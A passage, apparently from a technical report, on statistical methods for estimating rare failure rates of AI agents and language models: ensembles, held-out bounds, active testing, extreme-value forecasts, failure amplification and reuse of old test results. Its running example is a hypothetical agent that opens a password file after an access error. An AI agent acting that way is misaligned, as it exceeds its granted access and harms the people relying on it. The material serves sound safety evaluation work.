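The company's agent behaves partly at random, so a prediction of 50% can mean two different things. The members may agree that the agent fails the job half the time, or half of them may predict certain failure and the other half a certain pass. Write qⱼ for member j's prediction on one job and q̄ for the average over the members. The variance of the outcome of a single run splits into two parts:

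q̄(1 − q̄) = average of qⱼ(1 − qⱼ) + variance of qⱼ

The uncertainty in an ensemble's prediction has two parts. The first is outcome noise, the randomness that would remain even if we knew the agent's true failure rate on the job. The second is disagreement among the ensemble's models, which more tests can reduce.

| Predictions for one job | q̄ | Outcome noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member predicts 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
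| Half predict 0%, half predict 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

Both jobs have the same entropy and the same misclassification risk, so a rule based on either measure treats them alike. But a single test of the second job would show which ensemble members are right about it, while the first job's chance of failure would stay at 50% however often the testers ran it. For an agent that behaves at random, the company should choose jobs by how much the members disagree, weighted by how common each job is, rather than by entropy.

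Outcome noise averages out over thousands of future runs, but disagreement about the failure rate does not, so the distinction also affects the final estimate. An assessor should average the predicted failure probabilities. Counting every job with a probability below 50% as a pass would miss most of the failures of an agent that fails 5% of the time on many different jobs. Sorokin and Rao's interval and the two-stage design both assume that a repeated test gives the same result. Booth and Renganathan say that noisy systems would need an estimate built from predicted probabilities and new rules for how often to repeat a test.

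### Shared blind spots and held-out tests

Ensemble members that share data and features can all be wrong in the same way. If none of the company's 40 scenarios involves moving a database, every member has to extrapolate from other kinds of job, and all of them may predict a pass. Suppose database moves make up 5% of the work and the agent fails 20% of them. Those failures would add one percentage point to the overall failure rate, but the members' estimates could all leave it out and still be close to one another.

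Resampling helps a little with failures that the tests did find. A single failing scenario out of 40 is missing from about 36% of bootstrap samples, so the spread of the members' predictions reflects how much the estimate depends on that scenario. Combining different kinds of model varies how the members fill the gaps between tests, but adds no evidence about what is in those gaps. An ensemble also can't make up for missing features. If the agent fails when a server is down and no feature records the server's state, no member can predict those failures.

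Testers can find such errors with tests that were not used to fit the model. They fix the surrogate or ensemble, draw new jobs at random from the operating distribution, run them, and count the failures that the model did not predict. The true failure probability is at most the share of jobs predicted to fail plus the share of jobs that fail without being predicted to. This bound is the first step of Sorokin and Rao's derivation, but here real runs, rather than the surrogate's own uncertainty, measure the share of mistakes. The bound holds for any surrogate and for agents that behave randomly.

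Suppose the company's surrogate predicts that only the 9-hour jobs fail, which is 0.5% of the work. If 200 new held-out jobs contain no unpredicted failure, the exact 95% upper bound on the share of such failures is 1.5%. Adding the predicted 0.5% gives an upper bound of 2.0% on the failure probability. This is higher than the surrogate's own upper end of 0.9% because the held-out bound doesn't depend on the kernel being right. One unpredicted failure in the 200 would raise the 2.0% bound to 2.85%.

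To bring the bound down to 1%, the company would need 598 new jobs with no unpredicted failure, twice as many as the 299 in the direct plan. But the direct plan allows no failures, so an agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass it only 22% of the time. With a surrogate that correctly predicts every failure, the same agent would always pass the 598-job test. A good surrogate therefore helps the company show that failures are confined to a known part of the work, but the company still needs hundreds of random tests of everything else.

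### Features for language-model agents

The Gaussian process experiments above used at most seven numerical inputs. Renganathan and Booth list high dimensions, discontinuities and discrete or mixed inputs among the limitations of their method. An agent's task has all of these problems, because it consists of text, files, tools and permissions, and changing one word in an instruction may change what the agent does.

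A useful feature has to be known before the run, since the assessor needs it for thousands of jobs that nobody will run. This rules out the number of steps the agent took, even though long runs may well fail more often. A useful feature also has to be related to the cause of failure. For the company, reasonable candidates are the length of the job, whether the agent can reach passwords, how many systems it can change, and how often earlier agents failed the same scenario. Earlier agents' results are probably the most informative because they measure difficulty directly, but they exist only for scenarios that those agents attempted.

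An alternative is to have a language model turn the text of each task into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. This avoids having to judge which features of a task matter. However, two tasks on the same subject may have similar embeddings even if only one gives the agent a reason to look for a password. An embedding also has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, far too many to fit a model to 40 scenarios without strong assumptions.

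Even simple features can mislead when failures are few. Only two of the company's 40 scenarios failed. Suppose the testers consider 20 yes-or-no features, each present in 10 of the scenarios and none related to failure. Each feature has a 6% chance of being present in both failing scenarios by luck. If the features are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 is present in both is about 70%, and a surrogate could then attribute all the risk to that feature. The company should choose one or two features before it looks at the results, and use new tests to check any pattern it finds afterwards.

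### Active testing of language models

A language model can also serve as the surrogate. It takes the task itself as input, so the assessor doesn't have to choose features. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to evaluate a model with fewer labelled questions. In active testing, the assessor has a large pool of unlabelled questions and can pay experts to supply the correct answers to only some of them.

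The surrogate received a few labelled examples in its prompt and no further training. Its predicted answers show where the model under test is likely to do badly, and the assessor draws questions in proportion to that expected loss. Importance weights, adjusted for drawing each question only once, then correct the loss estimate for the uneven selection. A poor surrogate makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

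Berrada and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 3 on four text classification tasks and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In the main comparison, on the classification tasks with up to 400 labels, the median error was 32% lower than with randomly chosen questions. They measure squared error, so random selection would need roughly 1.5 times as many labels to match this. The surrogate could be much smaller than the model under test. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters worked well as a surrogate for one with 70 billion, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model did particularly well at choosing MMLU questions for Llama models.

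The paper also compares the weighted estimate with a plug-in estimate, which replaces the missing labels with the surrogate's predictions. The plug-in estimate did well in one case and much worse in the others. This supports using a surrogate to choose tests and real outcomes to compute the estimate.

Another result is more relevant to agents, because running the agent is often the main expense. Berrada and colleagues got good results by selecting questions using only the surrogate's uncertainty, so the expensive model had to answer only the selected questions. The company could have a small model read thousands of job descriptions and pick a few hundred for the agent to attempt.

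Active testing did badly in one case, where the 70-billion-parameter surrogate did not help to evaluate a model of the same size on film reviews because the dataset contained many wrong labels. Of the 45 reviews with the highest loss, 75% were mislabelled. Wrong labels probably caused trouble because a strong surrogate is confident about easy reviews and rarely selects them, so when it does select one with a wrong label, the large loss gets a large weight. The smaller surrogate worked well on the same data. A failure that a confident surrogate does not expect would have the same effect on the company's estimate, whether the failure was real or the grader's mistake.

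Berrada and colleagues also use the bootstrap to estimate the method's squared error from a single set of tests. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most experiments with at least 100 labels. The bootstrap has no theoretical guarantee here, because each question's selection depends on the earlier ones.

The study measured average loss on short questions that the models often got wrong. It did not test agents or failure rates near 1%, where a few hundred selected runs might contain only the failures that the surrogate predicted.

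## Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

Extrapolation estimates failure rates outside the tested conditions, whereas a surrogate model fills the gaps between tests. The assessor measures failures under conditions where they are common, fits a law to the measurements, and uses it to estimate the failure rate where failures are too rare to count. The law may be as simple as a straight line on a suitable scale. A few hundred tests can then give an estimate for a rate of one in 100,000. But the estimate can be wrong because of sampling error or because the law is wrong, and more tests under the same conditions reduce only the sampling error.

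Splitting also starts from common events, but it measures every stage on the way to the rare one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses such a chain of events to estimate how often language models give extremely long or repetitive answers. Extrapolation has no measurements between the failures observed and the rarer ones being estimated, so its estimate depends on the law still holding in that range.

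### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, extrapolate from a small set of test queries to the much larger number that a model receives in use. Their method uses each query's own failure probability instead of a single pass or failure:

1. For each of m test queries, find the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, either from the model's token probabilities or by sampling many answers.
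2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Rank the scores. The i-th highest gets the value S = i/(m+1), an estimate of the share of all queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
5. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, find the score that one query in n should exceed, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

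Suppose the invented company's testers can see the agent's token probabilities and use them to calculate, for each of 100 jobs, the chance that the agent opens a password file after an access error. The fitted line implies that one job in 10 has a chance of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 100 at least 10⁻⁴. On this scale, a straight line means that each tenfold step in rarity multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. The next exponents are −2.67 and −1.78, so the line predicts that one job in 1,000 has a chance of at least 0.2%, and one in 10,000 at least 1.7%.

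Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from such a line. The worst-query risk is the highest probability among n queries, or 1.7% for 10,000 of the company's jobs. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 10%, it is about one job in 260,000. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

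1 − Π (1 − pᵢ)

The risk for the company's 10,000 jobs is about 12%. Roughly nine tenths of it comes from jobs rarer than one in 100, few of which would appear in a 100-job test.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approaches one of three standard forms. One is the Gumbel distribution, for which the share of scores above x is

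1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(x−μ)/β) for large x

where μ and β set its location and spread. The logarithm of the right-hand side is a straight line in x. To explain why this form should apply to language models, Jones and colleagues draw an analogy with the way a model's prediction error falls as its training grows. That is a reason to try a straight line, but only forecasts can show whether it works.

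They tested the method on two kinds of behaviour, giving out prohibited information and choosing undesirable actions in multiple-choice questions. For the prohibited information, they used two Claude models from 2024 and the corresponding base models. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal fit, which assumes that all the scores follow a bell curve and estimates it from the whole test set.

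However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000. A developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be this wrong. The average also depends on how one scores estimates that span many orders of magnitude, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a new rule for scoring them.

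Most of these tests calculated the probability of one specific output, which takes little computing. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and looked for a keyword. When no test query had more than a 50% chance of producing the keyword but a later query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. The company couldn't afford to do the same with an agent, because measuring a probability of 10⁻⁴ by sampling takes more than 10,000 runs of a single job.

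*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) lowers this cost by using importance sampling to estimate each query's probability. It then forecasts the worst risk among queries it has not used. It had 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, and used 30% of this data to forecast the other 70%. This extrapolates by a factor of little more than two, which is much easier than forecasting for a large deployment.

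### The uncertainty around the forecast

Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, provide part of what such an estimate needs by splitting the forecast's error into three main parts:

error ≈ sampling noise + curvature − missing kinds of query

The sampling noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale, so an assessor can simulate it. The assessor draws m random numbers from an exponential distribution, whose tail is exactly straight, to represent the test scores, and n more to represent the scores in use. The assessor then fits the line to the simulated test scores, records how far its forecast misses the highest of the n scores, and divides the miss by the line's slope (the rise in score per unit of ln n). After many repetitions, the percentiles of these scaled misses, multiplied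 by the slope of the real line, give a band around the real forecast.

The noise is large. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate a mean squared error of 10.4, in units of ln n, for a forecast from the ten highest scores in 44 test queries to 891 queries in use. The square root is 3.2, so the typical error is equivalent to misjudging the number of queries by a factor of 25. An error of that size would move the company's forecast from 1.7% down to about 0.07% or up to about 10%. The company's error would probably be larger, because it extrapolates by a factor of 100 instead of 20. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that no forecast that shifts and scales with the same ten scores could have a mean squared error below 5.1, which corresponds to a factor of about 10.

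The method also tends to forecast too high when the tail is straight. The highest test score is, on average, rarer than its assigned value of S suggests, so the forecast rises too quickly. When the deployment is 100 times as large as a big test set, the average forecast matches the riskiest query in a deployment 4.6 times larger than the actual one. This may partly explain why only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias but not the noise.

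The simulated band does not include the error from fitting a straight line to scores that curve. The forecast is too high if the scores rise more slowly than the line as queries become rarer, and too low if they rise faster.

Like a bootstrap interval, the band also doesn't account for kinds of query that are missing from the test. Suppose one job in 1,000 involves moving a database, and the agent has a 30% chance of opening a password file in such a job. About 90% of 100-job tests would contain no database moves, while 10,000 jobs in use would contain about ten. The forecast of 1.7% would then be far too low, even if the other jobs lay exactly on a line.

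Schwarzer and Niekum also found forecasts that were too low, using real user prompts marked as toxic. They calculated the chance that a model's answer begins with an offensive word, and the forecast of the highest chance on any prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast for Qwen3-0.6B from 250 prompts to 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60. The eleven results are not independent, since they come from one dataset and one behaviour. But they are a reason for caution about Jones and colleagues' results, because that study generated its queries on each topic from a single set of instructions. Real users' queries are more varied, so a small test set is more likely to miss a rare kind of query.

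Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself until the scores of its riskiest queries follow the line. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. The training requires many scored queries, and an assessor judging a finished system can't use it. Schwarzer and Niekum also caution that it can make the risk score a worse measure of safety.

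### Amplifying a failure

The assessor can also change the model instead of the number of queries. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) does this for models that were fine-tuned (trained further) to suppress a failure. In its main example, Qwen3-8B has to write a program that compares two secret codes. A secure program takes the same time whether or not the codes match. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can reveal information about the secret. Fine-tuning made this failure so rare that 2,000 runs typically contained none.

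ALE reverses the effect of the fine-tuning until the failure becomes common. Let M be the original model and N the fine-tuned one. For each possible next token u, a family of models has the probabilities

ln p_α(u) = ln p_M(u) + α·d(u) − ln Z, with d(u) = ln p_M(u) − ln p_N(u)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model and α = 0 gives the original. Positive values go beyond the original model, in the direction opposite to the fine-tuning.

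ALE next chooses the value of α at which to measure the failure rate. If α is too small, failures are still rare. If it is too large, nearly every run fails, so the failure rate levels off and no longer follows the line. ALE generates 128 outputs at each of several values of α and measures how far their probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Nobody has to label which of these outputs failed. A formula turns the distances into a rough curve of the failure rate, and ALE picks the α at the upper end of the last stretch where the logarithm of that curve is nearly straight. In the example, this was α = 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 labelled runs (12%) failed.

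A line needs a slope as well as a point, and ALE gets both from the same batch. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs. The slope of its logarithm is therefore the average, over the failures, of how quickly each output's own log probability changes with α. Statisticians call this quantity the output's score. It is

Σ [d(uₜ) − d̄ₜ]

where the sum covers the tokens of the output and d̄ₜ is the average of d over the tokens that the amplified model could have written at that point. If s is the average score of the failures, the estimated failure rate at another setting β is

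P(β) = P(α) · exp[(β − α)s]

If s were 1.5, for instance, the estimate for the fine-tuned model would be 12.1% × e^(−5.5 × 1.5), or 0.0032%.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 targets, each a model paired with a programming task. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of them. Twelve of the targets required complete function bodies from CWEval, a benchmark for secure programming. Two of the four misses were among these twelve, with estimates 0.12 and 5.03 times the direct count.

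The estimate of 0.12 shows how the method can go wrong when the rare failures differ from the amplified ones. Direct counting found eight failures in 100,000 runs. In all eight, the program used the safe function but did not handle an error correctly, so it failed the benchmark's test, but this did not show that it was unsafe. Only one of the eight programs matched any of the amplified failures. The estimate of 5.03 came from a batch in which 30% of the runs failed, so the curve may already have been levelling off.

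The total of 37 out of 41 is also somewhat favourable to ALE. It excludes one pair of models for which 68% of the amplified runs failed and ALE gave no estimate, because of a rule that rejects batches with more failures than passes. Reichherzer and colleagues added this rule after collecting that pair's direct counts. Without it, ALE would have overestimated the pair's two rates by factors of 11 and 71, and the total would be 37 out of 43. The researchers also left out targets with fewer than five failures in the direct count, so the results provide little evidence about the rarest failures.

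ALE reduces labelling more than it reduces computation. For the short expressions, it used about 14,300 labelled runs but generated about 50,200 outputs in total. An agent's runs are expensive even without labels, so ALE would save less when testing an agent. The method also needs the token probabilities of both models, which the company could get only from the developer or by using an open model.

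### Extrapolating or reweighting the same failures

The assessor can also reweight the amplified batch to the target model by importance sampling. This does not require a straight line, but the batch must contain the kinds of failure that the target produces. These results for five of the function-body targets give each estimate as a multiple of the direct count:

| Target's failing programs also found among amplified failures | ALE's extrapolation | Reweighting the same batch |
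|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

In the first row, the reweighted estimate was about 1% of the direct count. Its bootstrap interval ran only from 0.8% to 2% of the count, because the batch lacked the target's kinds of failure. In the second row, the reweighted estimate was far too high, which can happen when one rare failure gets most of the weight. The extrapolated estimates were much closer to the direct count in both rows, but none of the amplified failures matched the target's programs, so some of this agreement may be luck.

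When the amplified failures included nearly all the target's programs, reweighting was usually more accurate. An assessor can't know in advance what share they include, because calculating it requires the direct count. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore report the extrapolated estimate and use reweighting as a check. A large gap between the two estimates is a warning that one may be wrong, but it doesn't show which.

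### Widening the band for an uncertain law

For ALE, Reichherzer and colleagues give a formula that separates sampling error from an error in the law. If Δ is the distance in α from the measured point to the target, and C is the largest curvature anywhere between them, then

|error in ln P(β)| ≤ |error in ln P(α)| + Δ·|error in s| + CΔ²/2

In the example with 124 failures, a slope of 1.5 and a distance of 5.5, sampling error alone gives a 95% band from 0.0012% to 0.0084% if the slope has a standard error of 0.09. If the slope could also change by up to 0.1 for each unit of α, the band widens to between 0.0003% and 0.04%. We can estimate the curvature at the measured point from the failures in the batch, but not along the rest of the path. Reichherzer and colleagues' sampling bands for the function bodies do not account for curvature.

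Since no one can measure C directly, an assessor has to find out how much the answer depends on the law. One way is to fit rival laws, as METR did with its time horizons. The company's two points, one job in 10 at 10⁻⁶ and one in 100 at 10⁻⁴, fit each of these laws exactly:

| Law | One job in 1,000 | One job in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 0.11% | 0.47% |
| Straight line in ψ | 0.22% | 1.7% |
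| Straight line in ln p | 1% | 100% |

The last law can't hold beyond one job in 10,000, because the probability would exceed 100%, but it could hold over part of that range. The generalized Pareto distribution is more flexible because it has an extra parameter that lets the tail curve. With only ten scores, the standard error of that parameter is about 0.3, which is too large to distinguish a straight tail from a noticeably curved one.

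The assessor should also vary the fitting window, for example by using the 5, 10 and 20 highest scores. If the forecast steadily rises or falls as the window grows, the tail is probably curved. The equivalent check for ALE is to move the measured point. When Reichherzer and colleagues moved it two units closer to the original model, 31 of 35 targets still had an estimate, and 29 of these were within a factor of three of the direct count. When they moved it one unit further away, all 35 had an estimate but only 6 were that close, so choosing the point with the most failures would have made the estimates less accurate.

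A stronger check is to predict a rate that the testers have the budget to measure. Suppose the company calculates the chance of failure for 5,000 more jobs. The straight line in ln p predicts that about five of them will have a chance of at least 1%, while the straight line in ψ predicts about one and the log-normal law 0.1. If the testers find none, they can reject the line in ln p, because the probability of finding none would be less than 1% if it were correct. That probability is 38% under the line in ψ and 91% under the log-normal law, so the result barely helps testers choose between those two. With ALE, the original model lies between the amplified model and the fine-tuned one, so testers can often count its failures first.

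Passing such a check supports the law only up to the number of queries checked. Jones and colleagues checked deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test set and suggest that the method could extend to billions of queries, which would be six orders of magnitude from a test set of 1,000. In the formula for ALE, the effect of curvature on the logarithm grows with the square of the distance. If a constant curvature makes a forecast wrong by a factor of 3, a forecast at twice the distance will be wrong by a factor of 81.

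The company should base a safety decision on the highest upper end among the laws that pass its checks, including each law's sampling error. This range has no stated coverage, because nobody knows the probability that one of the chosen laws is right. The company should therefore still rely on 299 clean runs for its 1% limit and extrapolate only for rates too low to test directly.

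## Reusing earlier results after the system or its inputs change

The invented company's developers have changed the agent since the 200-run test in which it failed four times. The testers have run the new version once on each of 50 new scenarios, without a failure. Those runs alone give an upper bound of 5.8%, so the testers would like to use the older results as well. Whether they can depends on what has changed:

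| What changed | Can old data correct for it? | What the correction requires |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | Yes, for kinds of input that the old tests covered | The new share of each kind, and an unchanged failure rate within each kind |
| The grader | Yes, if the testers kept the logs | Regrading the old runs |
| The system | Only in part | New runs, and a judgement of how alike the two versions are |
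| How the system behaves in tests compared with use | No | Results from real use or a close copy of it |

A change in the grader is the easiest kind to deal with. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compare test results for several OpenAI models. They use recalculated figures for the oldest, GPT-5, because the graders had changed since its release.

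Without the logs, the testers need the old grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. They can't reuse the share of its flags that were real failures, because that share changes with the failure rate, as Lee and colleagues show. In the earlier example, the share fell from 65% to 15% after the repair. Multiplying the repaired agent's flagged rate by the old 65% would give a failure rate of 0.77%, almost four times the true rate.

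### A different mix of inputs

Let P₀(x) be the share of task x in the old tests, P₁(x) its share in the new work, and q(x) the chance of failing on it. If q(x) has not changed, the new failure probability is

p₁ = Σ P₁(x) q(x) = Σ P₀(x) · [P₁(x)/P₀(x)] · q(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the old mix, with each task weighted by w(x) = P₁(x)/P₀(x), so the testers can estimate it from the old runs with the importance-sampling formula, although the old mix was not chosen to suit the new one. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) presents this reweighting as the standard remedy for covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the system's response to each input stays the same.

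Suppose the company's agent fails on 1% of routine jobs and 6% of hard ones. With 80% routine jobs and 20% hard ones, the failure rate is 2%. If the mix changes to 50% of each, the rate rises to 3.5%, although the agent is the same. Each old routine run now gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each hard run a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The average squared weight is 1.56, so by the usual formula the 200 old runs are equivalent to about 200/1.56 = 128 runs from the new mix. For estimating the failure rate, they are only as informative as about 90 such runs, because most of the failures come from the 40 hard runs.

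*Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) points out that the method, like importance sampling, gives no estimate for inputs that could not have appeared in the old tests. If database moves now make up 5% of the work and no old scenario involved one, they could add anything from 0 to 5 percentage points to the failure rate, so the company has to test some of them.

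The weights can also be wrong. If the testers estimate the new share of hard jobs from 50 recent jobs, its standard error is about 7 points. This adds only 0.35 points of error to the estimated failure rate, because the failure rates for the two kinds of job differ by 5 points. But describing jobs by many features instead of one requires many more weights, and *Stratified Learning* (2021) warns that this may sharply increase the variance of the weighted estimate.

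A common compromise is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, a method that *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to the statistician Shimodaira. With a power of 0.5, and weights rescaled to average 1, the company's old runs would count as 180 runs instead of 128. But the estimate would centre on 2.7% instead of 3.5%, and underestimating the failure rate is the more dangerous error.

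### When old inputs no longer resemble new ones

Reweighting also assumes that a job classed as hard today is as hard as one classed as hard last year. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that the prompts people send to a deployed model change considerably over time. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured how this kind of change affects test results. They ran 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated questions and used each model's score on older questions to predict its score on newer ones.

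The prediction error grew steadily with the age of the questions. Using only the most recent year's questions reduced the average error by about a third compared with averaging all earlier years. The direction of change also varied, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models doing worse on newer questions in a test of scientific citations but better on newer questions about the news.

These results are a good reason to record the date of every test, but they don't justify discarding the older tests when failures are few. If the company kept only the newest 50 of its 200 runs, the standard error would double. Discarding the other 150 is worthwhile only if the failure rate has changed by more than the extra sampling error, and four failures are too few to tell whether it has.

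Engineers face the same question when they move a system to a new setting. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused the inertial platform from Ariane 4. The belief that Ariane 5 would place no greater demands on the platform was wrong.

### Discarding, pooling or discounting results from an old version

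A new version can change q(x) for every task, and no reweighting of inputs corrects for that. The company can discard the old results, pool them with the new ones, or give them partial weight. A power prior does the last of these by raising the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ (likelihood of new data) × (likelihood of old data)ᵃ × (initial prior)

For k failures in n new runs, k₀ failures in n₀ old runs and a uniform initial prior, the posterior distribution of the failure probability is

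Beta(1 + k + a·k₀, 1 + (n − k) + a·(n₀ − k₀))

With a = 0.5, the 200 old runs count as 100 runs with 2 failures. The last column of the table uses the old test's effective sample size of 80 runs, with 1.6 failures.

| Weight on the old results | 95% upper bound, old runs treated as independent | 95% upper bound, old runs counted as 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (discard) | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 (discount) | 4.1% | 4.8% |
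| 1 (pool) | 3.6% | 4.3% |

The old results lower the upper bound here because the new test is small, but none of the bounds is close to the company's 1% limit. After a larger new test, the old failures would raise the bound. If the new version passed 300 runs, the upper bound would be 1.0% without the old results and 1.8% with all 200 pooled as independent runs. The company must therefore decide how much weight to give the old results before it sees the new ones. Otherwise, it could pick whichever weight gives the smallest upper bound.

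### Why the data say little about the discount

A normalized power prior estimates a from the data by putting a prior on it and updating that prior. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, show that this hardly works when the old and new results agree. In their example, 71.5% and 70.9% of patients had the outcome in two trials of the same drug, yet a uniform prior for a led to a posterior that was still almost uniform. Even with unlimited data and perfect agreement, the average of a would rise only from 0.5 to 0.6. Pawel and colleagues explain that the unit of information here is the data set, so two trials give only two observations of how much trials differ, however many patients each contains.

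Disagreement between the two data sets is more informative, at least in large samples. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, 2023) proves that if they differ at all, the posterior for the discounting parameter a converges to zero as the samples grow. But when failures are few, even a large difference in failure rates is hard to detect. An agent that still fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 50 independent runs, and one that fails 0.2% of the time has a 90% chance. In the company's model, the probability of 50 clean runs is 25% with a weight of 0.25, 30% with a weight of 0.5 and 33% with full pooling, so a clean result is only weak evidence for one weight over another.

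*From priors to performance* (2026) covers another method, which mixes a prior based on the old data with a vague prior and updates the weight on each. This can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose the company gives each prior a weight of 50% and uses a uniform distribution as the vague one. After the 50 clean runs, the weight on the old data rises to 94%. This can happen even if the two versions are not alike, because a uniform prior puts the average failure rate at 50% and so makes 50 clean runs very improbable.

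The company therefore has to set the discount mainly from information other than the two tests. A weight near 1 might be justified after a small edit to the agent's instructions, and a weight near 0 after a change of underlying model. Results from many earlier updates would be better evidence because they would show how much the failure rate usually changes. A hierarchical model could use them to set the discount. Without such results, the company should report the bound at several weights, as in the table, and base its decision on the highest bound.

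Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations, many of which occurred in at most a few dozen of every 100,000 answers. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Assuming that no rate would change gave a strong forecast overall. The researchers' method, which replayed old conversations on the new model, did no better on average, but it was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds that changed most. Old rates are thus a reasonable starting point, but relying on them alone would miss the changes that matter most.

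### The claim that a new version is no worse

Developers may be unable to say how alike two versions are but still be confident that the new one is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues calculate how much this belief supports. Suppose the assessor knows that the old failure probability is p₀ and has confidence c that the new one is no higher. Before any tests, the expected failure probability could be as high as

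1 − c(1 − p₀)

With p₀ = 2% and c = 90%, the worst case is 11.8%, because the 10% doubt could again mean certain failure. Fifty clean runs reduce it to about 2.1%. For a bug fix, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious value of c, since programmers are more likely to improve a program than to make it worse. The worst case after 50 clean runs is then about 2.5%.

More clean runs would never bring the figure below 2%, because a version that is "no worse" may fail just as often as the old one. If the old version really failed 2% of the time, the company can't reach its 1% limit this way. It needs evidence of how much better the new version is.

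Pooling old and new test results can underestimate the new system's failure probability, even when the new system is certain to be no worse than the old one. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system's failure probability is uncertain, with an average of about 0.1%, and the new system passes 10,000 tests. Using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one gives an expected failure probability of 0.0083%, but the same beliefs are consistent with a value as high as 0.0138%. In that worst case, the new system is no better than the old one if the old one was good, and only just good enough to pass the tests if the old one was bad.

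### Replaying the same scenarios on both versions

The testers can compare two versions more precisely by running both on the same scenarios, because some of the differences in difficulty cancel out. With M scenarios, and the variances taken across the scenarios' average results, the squared standard error of the difference in failure rates is

[Var(old) + Var(new) − 2 Cov(old, new)] / M

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison generally. The covariance between the two versions' results is zero if they ran on unrelated scenarios, and positive if both tend to fail on the same ones. In the company's data, the correlation between two runs of one scenario was about 0.37. If each scenario's failure rate were the same in both versions, pairing would reduce the variance of the estimated difference by 37% with one run per version and by about 75% with five. Repeated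 runs therefore help more in a paired comparison than in estimating a single failure rate.

The benefit of pairing shrinks as the two versions diverge. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measured this for image classifiers tested before and after the images were distorted. Pairing cut the standard error by about 40% for digital distortions, but by less than 10% for the most extreme photographs of reprinted or redisplayed images. Pairing can also reduce grading, because identical answers from the two versions contribute nothing to the difference, as *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out. This helps mainly with short answers, since an agent's long runs are seldom identical.

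Pairing measures the change between versions, not the new version's failure rate. If the new version passes all 50 replayed scenarios, the upper bound on its failure rate in similar new scenarios is still no lower than 5.8%, because the testers have only 50 clean runs.

A small average change can also hide large changes in opposite directions. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested two versions of each of two small models on the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times per version. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points. But accuracy clearly improved on 321 questions and clearly fell on 270, and it fell on physics overall. Shuffling the version labels showed that chance was unlikely to explain the number of questions that got worse for Llama, but could explain it for the other model, Qwen. The company should therefore compare the two versions family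 by family as well as overall.

### Choosing which old tests to repeat

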